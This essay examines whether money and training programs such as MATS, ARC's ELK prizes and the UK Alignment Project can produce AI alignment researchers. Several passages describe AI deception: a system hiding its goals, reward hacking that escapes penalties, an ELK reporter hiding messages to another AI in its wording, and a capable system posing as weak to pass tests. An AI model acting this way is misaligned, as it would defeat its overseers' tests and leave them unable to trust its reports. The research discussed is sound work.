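# Can money and training programs produce AI alignment researchers at scale?

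## Yudkowsky's argument that money cannot buy alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their designers intend. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the problem, the worry is that trained systems can behave as though they had goals while their makers struggle to understand or control what those goals are.

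Alignment research has no standard degree. A newcomer typically joins a student group or takes a short course, tries a part-time project, gets into a fellowship and then looks for a research job. One such fellowship, MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), lasts about three months and pairs each newcomer with a mentor, an established researcher who supervises the project. Donors pay for much of this. The main one is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work. Spending meant to increase the number or quality of people in a field is called field-building.

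Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that money will buy very little of the research that matters. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He later rejected that assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Most concern the technical problem, but the last seven concern the people working on it, including point 40, which is about paying geniuses to do alignment research.

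### Why alignment results are hard to check

A feedback loop is the process by which a researcher finds out whether a result is right, and it is tight when the answer comes quickly and clearly. A chess player loses the game, and a mathematician's colleague finds the hole in the proof. Alignment research offers much less of this feedback, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons. Researchers can observe what a system does but have no general way to verify what it is aiming at, and a deceptive system could behave just like an honest one. A system's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may pass every test its makers thought to run. The most important test comes when a system is first powerful enough to kill everyone, and nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

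Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, described a concrete version of this problem in *Returning to ARC* (2026). When developers penalise a model for bad behaviour and the behaviour stops, the model may no longer pursue reward by illicit means, or it may still do so and have become better at avoiding the penalty. The test scores can look the same either way.

The difficulty does not apply equally to all systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that a person can read a weaker system's transcript, see whether it did something wrong, and fix it. That check becomes unreliable once the system is smarter than the person reading. Researchers may therefore get quite good feedback on today's models, but it is unclear how much of it will apply to smarter ones.

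### Point 40, premise by premise

In point 40 Yudkowsky packs several claims into a few sentences. Taken apart, they run:

1. People with legible achievements (successes that outsiders can easily verify, such as a proved theorem or a won contest) made their names in fields with tight feedback loops. They might not do equally great work without them.
2. They chose fields where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
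3. They probably lack the particular ability that alignment requires, simply because it is rare.
4. They probably do not know where the real difficulties lie, and they cannot tell good alignment work from bad.
5. Funders cannot tell either, unless Yudkowsky stands over them and evaluates everything, which he lacks the stamina to do.

Hence a funder who pays $5 million apiece to such people should not expect great alignment work from them.

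The first three premises lower the odds that any single hire succeeds, but they alone would not rule out the plan. If one hire in a hundred made a central contribution, that contribution would cost a funder $500 million, which is a bargain if the alternative is extinction. Premises 4 and 5 block this reply, because a funder who cannot tell which of the hundred succeeded does not know whom to keep, whose results to build on, or what to look for in the next hundred.

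The argument depends heavily on premise 5, because it works only if judges are close to useless rather than merely unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of funded projects make real progress. A judge who cannot tell good projects from bad approves both at the same rate, so 2% of the approved projects are good. If a mediocre judge approves 90% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones, about 15% of the approved projects are good. Most are still noise, but a researcher could read through them and find something.

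Yudkowsky argues that money cannot buy alignment research. In point 38 he writes that the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from its absence, and that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, drowning out what little progress was happening elsewhere. He blames incentives, saying that nearly everyone in the field picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and that funders reward them for it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, calls a closely related habit "streetlighting."

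The support for premises 1 to 3 is thinner. Yudkowsky names no mathematician or physicist who took the money, tried and failed. Point 43 of his own list also fits awkwardly with his argument. There he imagines surviving worlds in which half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead "and made real progress there". String theorists are clearly legible geniuses, though their field lacks quick experimental feedback. The passage fits a milder reading of point 40, on which the talent exists but our world has failed to send it to the right problem early enough or with the right habits. On that reading, the state of the alignment field is a bigger obstacle than the rarity of talent.

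### Buying talent and training it

Point 40 is about paying people who already excel at something else to do alignment research. Most field-building money instead goes to training people who do not yet excel at anything in particular. Yudkowsky discusses his doubts about training in points 39 and 41.

In point 39 he says that he worked out the dangers without prompting, and that he finds it hard to be hopeful about someone who sat waiting for a persuasive argument. The ability to notice such difficulties unaided is opaque to him, and he does not know how to train it into others. He guesses that it involves "security mindset", roughly the habit of assuming that a design will fail and looking for how, and a willingness to work without established rules. In point 41 he says that reading his list cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write the list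 from scratch. He observes that nobody else wrote it during the five years or so when he was busy with other things. He had tried very hard to replace himself before his health declined further, but had not succeeded.

This claim is weaker than the one about buying. Yudkowsky does not know how to teach the skill and failed to find a successor, which is some evidence that it is hard to teach but far from showing that nobody can teach it. The test in point 41 is also a poor one, since someone able to write such a list may not want to, or may see the dangers differently. (Yudkowsky allows for one such case, someone who has the knowledge but could not write it up.) Christiano, for example, was already publishing his own analysis of how to align systems built from ordinary machine learning in 2016, and he judges that his guess there about the form advanced AI would take describes 2026 well.

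Both points also concern what Yudkowsky calls core researchers, people who find the flaws in the basic picture, and a field needs other people too. In a discussion on *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, one commenter argued that early alignment work needed conceptual thinkers, but that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field is short of people with the engineering skill to run experiments. If that is right, training programs have a much easier task than producing researchers like Yudkowsky. But the commenter assumes that the senior researchers' ideas are good. Yudkowsky denies this, and his point 38 applies to trainees' work as much as to that of exceptional researchers.

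Yudkowsky concedes that highly talented people who are genuinely interested and have done their reading, especially those still in their twenties, have better odds of making a core contribution than a random person off the street. These are roughly the people that fellowships try to recruit, but the comparison sets a low bar, and he gives no number for their odds.

### Paying after the work is done

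Yudkowsky would have somewhat more hope, though not "significant hope", in separating credible promises to pay anyone big money after they produce good work from advance payments to people who might produce it.

Paying afterwards is attractive because the funder need not guess who will succeed. An unknown person competes on equal terms with a medallist, and premises 1 to 3 stop mattering. The researcher carries the risk instead, which is hard on anyone without savings. But somebody must still decide whether the work was good, so premise 5 still applies. Waiting helps only if time reveals the answer, and on Yudkowsky's own account the decisive test comes too late to pay anyone.

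ARC ran something close to an experiment on this in early 2022. The subject was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows. In ARC's standard example, a camera watches a diamond. One AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show, and a second, the reporter, answers questions about what is really happening. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture. An honest reporter would answer that the diamond is gone. A reporter could instead predict what a person watching the screen would believe, and answer that the diamond is safe. When people can tell what really happened, both reporters give the same answers, so ordinary training does not favour the honest one.

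ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies. An entry had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already described, but it did not have to solve the problem. The top prize was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. ARC also paid a total of $11,000 to four people for proposals they had made before the contest, and these payments are the part closest to Yudkowsky's idea.

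An early round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records $70,000 in awards, the largest of them $20,000 to Sam Marks. By the close of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but none won $50,000. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most entries explored approaches it had already thought of.

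ARC also had an objection to each main type of proposal. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that a second AI finds useful, reasoning that true answers would be useful. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could hide information for the second AI in how it phrased its answers. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the form of the answers. ARC then described a subtler method, in which the reporter hides its message in details that the camera footage can neither confirm nor rule out. It paid those entrants because this objection relied on an extra assumption.

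ARC could judge the entries to some extent, because it replaced the question of whether a proposal makes AI safe with the much narrower question of whether it beats the objections on ARC's list. It still admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls", to standards that shifted between the two halves of the contest, and no doubt to plenty of mistakes. This counts against the strongest form of premise 5, because a competent researcher can act as the judge and a funder can hire one. It does not show that the narrow question was the right one to ask. The contest also did not test the effect of large sums, since its largest award was $20,000, compared with the $5 million that Yudkowsky had in mind for each genius.

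The contest may have worked better as a way to find people. ARC said a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another, is now ARC's vice-president of research, though he might have ended up there without any prize.

### Christiano's reply

Two weeks after the list appeared, Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) with 19 agreements and a longer list of disagreements, most of which he says he stated without argument. He disputes the view of research behind Yudkowsky's claim about paying geniuses $5 million, but does not address the claim itself.

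Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on a substantial amount. He thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems, and that relatively few work effectively on the problems most relevant to extinction. He notes that researchers in other fields choose problems just within reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, with no guarantee that it can be solved. He also expects that companies will be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to confront the problem until it is too late.

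Christiano thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures before then. He accepts the first claim but rejects the second, arguing that researchers can get some feedback from small-scale models of alignment failures, from standards for understanding a network's inner workings that they cannot yet meet, and from theoretical questions they cannot yet answer. If so, alignment is less foreign to a good scientist than premise 1 implies, and a judge of the research has some evidence to use.

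Christiano also questions how much MIRI's experience shows. He argues that society has spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. For example, MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let its operators shut it down. Yudkowsky thinks this failure helps show how fundamental the difficulty is, but Christiano considers it "not much evidence". He adds that when one version of an idea fails, Yudkowsky tends to become pessimistic about the whole line of research, even though later researchers will be free to choose a better version.

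Christiano, discussing whether people could check alignment proposals written by an AI, says that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every domain. If that holds for alignment, premise 5 is doubtful, because a funder's adviser could recognise good work that the adviser could never have done. But he is generalising from fields where checking works, and alignment may lack the decisive check. The ELK contest fits both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's. ARC found flaws in proposals fairly quickly, but it never had to certify that a proposal was sound, which is harder.

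The dispute continues. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. In the same article, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further, calling alignment much easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and recover. Christiano has become somewhat warier of learning by failure. In 2026 he estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and wrote that he would not count on the way they fail showing researchers how to fix them. He has therefore chosen a problem that provides its own feedback. ARC is trying to explain mathematically why trained networks behave as they do, and Christiano thinks that if this approach is going to fail, there is a good chance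 researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### MIRI's own attempts, and its move to policy

Yudkowsky's pessimism about finding researchers rests partly on two decades of trying. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities around existential risk and general problem-solving skill, including the rationality community. From 2013 it worked on the mathematical foundations of agents and on helping the young alignment field outside MIRI get off to a good start. Its outreach in those years was mostly aimed at people who might do technical work. In 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy research push. In December 2020, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that this push had "largely failed".

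These efforts were small. MIRI's annual spending from 2019 to 2024 peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest (MIRI, 2025). A billion dollars would have funded that team for about 130 years. MIRI's record is therefore poor evidence of what a billion dollars would do, though it does show that having Yudkowsky to judge the work was not enough.

MIRI changed course in 2023 because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than the leaders had expected. It began to prioritize policy and communication, with the aim of an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. A footnote to the same update is more pessimistic than anything in point 40. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at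 its current level of intelligence, and should first enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can work on the problem. On that view, even a funder with perfect judgement would be wrong to fund technical alignment research now.

Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change and recorded her dissent in the update. She thought MIRI could contribute most over the longer run through research. One reader objected in the comments that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds. Physicists had once spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest. The reader wanted more people working from different assumptions, which is a reason to fund newcomers, provided they do not all learn the subject from the same teachers.

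By December 2025 MIRI was supporting only a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its main product that year was Yudkowsky and Soares's bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its 2026 output includes a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI and a news channel called AI StopWatch. MIRI still offers training, though. In December 2025 *Announcing*, by yams, peterbarnett and colleagues on its governance team, invited applications for an eight-week research fellowship in AI governance, partly to find full-time staff. MIRI evidently thinks it can recognise good work by newcomers in that field.

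## What the money buys and what limits the field

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team (capacity-building is its name for field-building) gave away over $150 million in 2025, about twenty times what MIRI spent in its biggest year. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, explained the reasoning behind its grants in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in March 2026. The team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. It funds MATS, BlueDot Impact's online courses, the career adviser 80,000 Hours, a shared research centre in Berkeley called Constellation, and many conferences, workshops and student groups. It mostly leaves research funding to other teams, according to Open Philanthropy's call for proposals.

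### The multiplier argument

Bergal starts by comparing a little time spent on direct work with the same time spent trying to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, the recruiter has almost doubled their own lifetime impact.

Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability. It also assumes that the friend would not have come anyway, that the friend finds a post nobody equally good would have filled, and that the work is worth doing. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the last assumption, because doubling research that makes no progress achieves nothing.

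Suppose a researcher gives up one year to recruit one person, who then works in the field for 20 years. The recruit is half as productive as the researcher, and there is a one-in-five chance that they would not have entered the field otherwise. The expected gain is 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 years of work as good as the researcher's own. Much of the argument's appeal is that it still holds after large discounts. But if only one recruit in four finds a post where they add anything, the expected gain falls to half a year, which is less than the researcher would have contributed by continuing their own work.

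80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) gives a similar estimate for BlueDot. If BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 former participants now working in AI safety about 10% more likely to join the field, its seven staff are responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it.

Bergal concludes from the argument that many recent hires at research organisations such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start field-building organisations, and would do more good that way. She acknowledges that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told her that he did not know how many of those people could do this, but that any who could should strongly consider it. He also thought that MATS had proved at least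 competitive with Redwood's own approach to getting more safety research done.

### What 329 people said had influenced them

The main evidence that recruiting works comes from a survey that Bergal's team ran in 2023. It covered people working on global catastrophic risks or fairly likely to do so, including staff of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. An open-ended question asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path. Of 329 respondents, 60% named at least one program or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the effective altruism movement's conferences. Yudkowsky's writing came next at 11%, though he doubts that persuasive arguments produce core researchers.

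Bergal acknowledges the weaknesses. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations it was evaluating. Respondents knew their answers were going to a funder, which may have made them think of the funder's grantees. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, so they are of little use for judging newer programs. Only six people named MATS, which first took open applications in summer 2022.

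The sample also leaves out students who attended a group for a term and then chose another career, such as banking, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a group changes a career. Respondents described what had influenced their careers, not the quality of their research, and a program can lead someone into alignment research without making the research good.

Bergal says the stories she collected are partly cherry-picked, but they show how a program might change a decision. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was "pretty sure" of going into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try safety work without being certain about it, and he turned down a trading firm for a year of internships. Marius Hobbhahn had been preparing for AI safety since his first week of university, when someone handed him a book on superintelligence. A personal grant meant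 he didn't have to worry about money, and MATS gave him time to develop a research plan and find colleagues. He then founded Apollo Research, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". In both cases the program made it less risky to try something the person was already considering.

### Student groups

University groups ranked first in the survey, and funders now treat them as a separate strategy. A typical group runs an introductory reading course, takes its more committed members on retreats with professional researchers, and encourages them to apply for opportunities. Two of the people Bergal interviewed came through Harvard's group. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, recalled that its members "made sure to bump me to apply". Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris at a retreat, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee.

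Coefficient Giving funds such groups directly and through Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship gives student organisers money and a more experienced organiser as a mentor. In autumn 2025 the fellowship had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos, and it has since passed 100 per semester. In September 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years for the groups and its other programs. Kairos plans to hire regional organisers and start groups at more top universities.

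Kairos had worried that students would take too long to become useful. It used to estimate that the best of them would need one to three years. It now estimates five to nine months, partly because more people are leaving university or good jobs to start immediately. That estimate covers only the people it considers most promising, roughly the top tenth of its research program and the top third of Pathfinder.

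Critics object to the pressure recruiters put on people. One commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pushed into AI work whatever their skills. Another commenter replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and policy staff, and that Kairos words its decision emails to nudge some applicants towards other options. Another defended the pressure, arguing that the situation is an emergency and many people should drop what they are doing.

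The objection about deference is harder to answer. Kaufman said he probably wouldn't have considered the problem seriously without being around smart people who were convinced of it, and people Hobbhahn looked up to nudged him. Most people enter most professions this way. But Yudkowsky was looking for people who notice the difficulties unprompted, and a group that recruits through admiration may select for nearly the opposite. That isn't inevitable. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, spent much of her time with the Oxford group's AI safety enthusiasts arguing with them. A student organiser replied to critics of Kairos that its programs also teach people to judge whether their work helps, including whether they should work at an AI company at all.

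The groups may also put off the people they most want. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable students can be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and other good options. It thinks one bad impression rarely does lasting damage, but acknowledges that people who stay away are hard to survey.

Some critics think recruiting has done net harm by speeding up AI. One commenter on Bergal's post counted the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as results of early outreach about AI risk. Bergal replied that anyone who counts those harms must also credit outreach with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risk, and that without this movement the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them. She expects outreach to speed up AI much less now that the field attracts so much money from elsewhere.

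Another commenter gave a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people do capabilities work (making AI more powerful) and 1,000 do safety work. A program that sends 500 people to each side would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. A critic of Kairos replied that this misses the point if companies need safety researchers to build and sell stronger systems, because training more of them then speeds everything up. Who is right depends on whether a shortage of safety work would slow the companies down, which the ratio doesn't show.

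### From a shortage of money to a shortage of supervisors

Field-builders have argued for a decade about whether the field lacks talent or money. 80,000 Hours told readers in 2015 that people who wanted to do good should worry more about talent gaps than funding gaps. Alignment grantmakers long agreed, and John Wentworth recalled in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023) that for years they had run out of promising people and projects before money.

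The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with a foundation that had become a major donor to AI safety. By the middle of 2023, Wentworth was hearing that money had become the main limit on the field. His evidence was mostly word of mouth, though one grants round had also drawn far more applications than it could fund.

The money has since returned. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion from its main donor, Good Ventures, into AI grants that year. Dozens of other philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions within several years. Those in the field now complain of a shortage of particular kinds of people.

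MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before quality drops, so even organisations with money to spare hire only people who need little supervision. They identify these people through trusted colleagues who have worked with them. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months, although some organisations thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has a stake in mentoring being seen as valuable. If they are right, extra recruits add little until there are more supervisors, and recruits take years to become supervisors.

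Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the scarcest people are those who start organisations and training programs. He wrote that applications from would-be mentors were growing 50% a year and those from trainees even faster, while the number of working researchers grew only 25% a year. At that rate the field would take about ten years to grow tenfold. Kidd wants it to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, which would require annual growth of 33% to 78%. He acknowledged a conflict of interest and called his post "a lot of hot takes".

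Training has tilted towards research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that fellowships would train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other roles. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few qualified people responded when it advertised a job helping to run it.

A critic of Kidd's post who had experience judging grant applications thought that faster growth would make judging harder, because some rejected applicants learn to look like the people who get in, and the signals that selectors rely on lose their value. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every program, and that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. This didn't convince the critic, and fairly so, since the rate would also fall if more people were gaming the process. Kidd also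 pointed to rising mentor ratings and coding scores. The critic, who disagreed with Kidd about what makes a good trainee, thought this showed only that MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted coding skill.

### Why the money sits idle

Muehlhauser suggests that grantmakers are the scarcest input. He wrote that a new one at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. When the organisation hires one fewer, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

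The blogger Scott Alexander found this puzzling. In a comment, he named five organisations, including Apollo, MATS and the evaluation group METR, that he thought could each put an extra $10 million to good use. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller donor that sometimes hires him and others as temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and allocate millions of dollars. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same if this works, and whether the smaller fund should stop if it does not.

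Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.
- More money would do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of a grant.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving cannot reassess every grantee every few months.
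- It is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

He also knew things about some of the smaller fund's grantees that made him doubt them. He added that most of his team's new staff time would go into working out what the field lacks and finding founders to build it, which takes far longer than answering applications.

Only the last two of his four reasons describe a shortage of grantmakers. When an organisation falls below the funding bar, hiring more grantmakers would not get the money spent unless they found something better to fund. The case for hiring therefore depends heavily on whether searching for founders works. Aaron Scher, another commenter, called this the key question and had seen no evidence to justify confidence in the approach. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with it but gave no results.

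Marcus Abramovitch also doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or one grantmaker for every 28 workers, which he thought was plenty. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the estimate of 1,400 was too low, and that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them.

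Muehlhauser had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. A rejection email that a commenter later posted mentioned over 1,500 applications. Both can be true if very few applicants have the judgement that the job needs, which would be a mild version of Yudkowsky's premise 5. Coefficient Giving believes that its staff can tell good projects from bad, but it behaves as though people with that ability are rare. Alternatively, its hiring standard may be too high. A grantmaker whose grants did half as much good as a colleague's would still do more good than leaving the money unspent, unless bad grants do real harm or supervising that person takes too much of managers' time, which Muehlhauser did say was scarce. Another commenter cited Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, as a reason for care.

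### Grants to established academics

Grants to established academics come closer than training programs to testing Yudkowsky's claim about paying proven geniuses. The most ambitious scheme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. That was a substantial sum for this field, where Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025).

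By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101, helped those applicants sharpen their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, and grantees can consult one of the institute's alignment researchers throughout. This partly answers premise 4, since a newcomer who does not know where the difficulties lie can ask someone who has at least studied them.

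Several recipients are the sort of people Yudkowsky had in mind. Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach, but theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. Several economists are also recipients, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced two more, Smolin and Piotr Dworczak.

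*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that Canada added, each funded at $165,000 for a year. In one, Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto will train models on simulated particle-physics data. Because the researchers know the truth behind the data, they can check whether a model has learned it, a tight feedback loop that alignment usually lacks. Other money went to people already in the field. For instance, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen will employ five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

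The first results are now appearing. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the economics of incentives to an AI system whose aims and abilities are both unknown. They assume that a capable system can deliberately fail a test, but a weak one cannot pass a test that is beyond it. In their simplest setting, the designer wants the system's action *a* to match the state of the world *θ* and loses (*a* − *θ*)² when it does not. The system prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit.

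If more capable systems are less biased, a capable one has no reason to pose as weak, because the designer would then trust it less. Testing lets the designer do as well as if she had known the system's ability and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, a capable one gains by posing as weak and harmless. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can then do no better than give every system the same permissions, so testing is useless.

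This is a clean result on a problem that alignment researchers care about, and it appeared about six months after the institute announced the grants. It counts somewhat against premise 1, since people from another field quickly applied their tools to alignment. But Bergemann and colleagues call their examples "deliberately stylized" and the paper preliminary, and a developer cannot use the mathematics to determine which of the two cases holds. Yudkowsky expects the bad one. Other researchers have cited the work in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which was funded by an Australian government department that also backs the Alignment Project. The project also helped fund *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), alongside Coefficient Giving.

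A grant to a professor can also buy supervision. Coefficient Giving's grant to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson supports one of the researchers behind *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on having AI systems argue against each other. If the main shortage is of senior supervisors, a famous scientist may contribute more by supervising others than by trying to solve alignment alone.

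The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a similar program earlier, with less emphasis on newcomers. It invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) in February of that year, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, which went to 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov. Their subjects included safety-aware learning algorithms and reinforcement learning that follows a specification. These are respectable topics in mainstream machine learning, and academics might well have pursued them without any interest in systems more capable than people. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. Schmidt Sciences, another science funder, is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

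None of these grants tests the effect of very large sums. The Alignment Project's grants average about £450,000, which is far below Yudkowsky's $5 million and also has to cover a team and its costs. The grantees also chose to apply, so nobody recruited them against their inclinations. In February the UK AI Security Institute said a second round would open in the summer. By August it had closed applications and thought a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

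## Whether the programs turn people into researchers

AI safety has far more workers than it did when Yudkowsky wrote his list. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people did technical work in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one.

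McAleese listed 70 technical organisations and guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. The guesses for AI companies look low (40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI) because McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full-time. One commenter pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since the 2022 version. If that pattern held, the true number for 2025 was probably one and a half to two times as high as the estimate. Some of the non-technical figures are too high. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 people, but an employee there commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks.

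The growth rate is less certain. For earlier years, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This inflates the early numbers and lowers the estimated growth rate, which McAleese puts at 21% a year. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year, but part of that rise may come from organisations that the 2022 list missed.

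Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. The closest figure comes from Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, who said in an October interview that roughly two to three thousand people were working full-time on making AI go well.

Kairos and Constellation expected fellowships to train roughly 2,000 researchers in 2026, more than three times the number of technical workers McAleese had counted a year earlier. Even if McAleese missed half the field, the field cannot absorb most of those people unless it suddenly grows much faster. McAleese's count also includes people who run the programs, such as 20 at MATS and 18 at Constellation. So a rising headcount is weak evidence that training works, and the programs' own records of what their graduates do are more useful.

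### How MATS works and where its alumni go

MATS has published more about its results than most programs have. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program, and about 120 got in. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the program as its largest so far, with 100 mentors.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes three stages of selection. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. For experimental research, models then graded the remaining applicants against written criteria, with 50% of the score for research skill, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them and made offers to those at the top.

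MATS fellows spent 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely. They received $15,000, housing, meals, $12,000 for computing and a research manager. MATS says about three quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three programs a year. For winter 2027 it is offering fellows $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. It has also started paying people for longer. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a MATS Residency of 6 to 24 months, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for up to 30 researchers with their own agendas.

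More than 500 researchers have been through MATS. Of those who finished before 2025, MATS says that 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Apollo Research is the best-known organisation founded by alumni. It is reasonable to leave out recent graduates, who have had little time to find work, but the 80% therefore doesn't cover the much larger groups MATS now trains.

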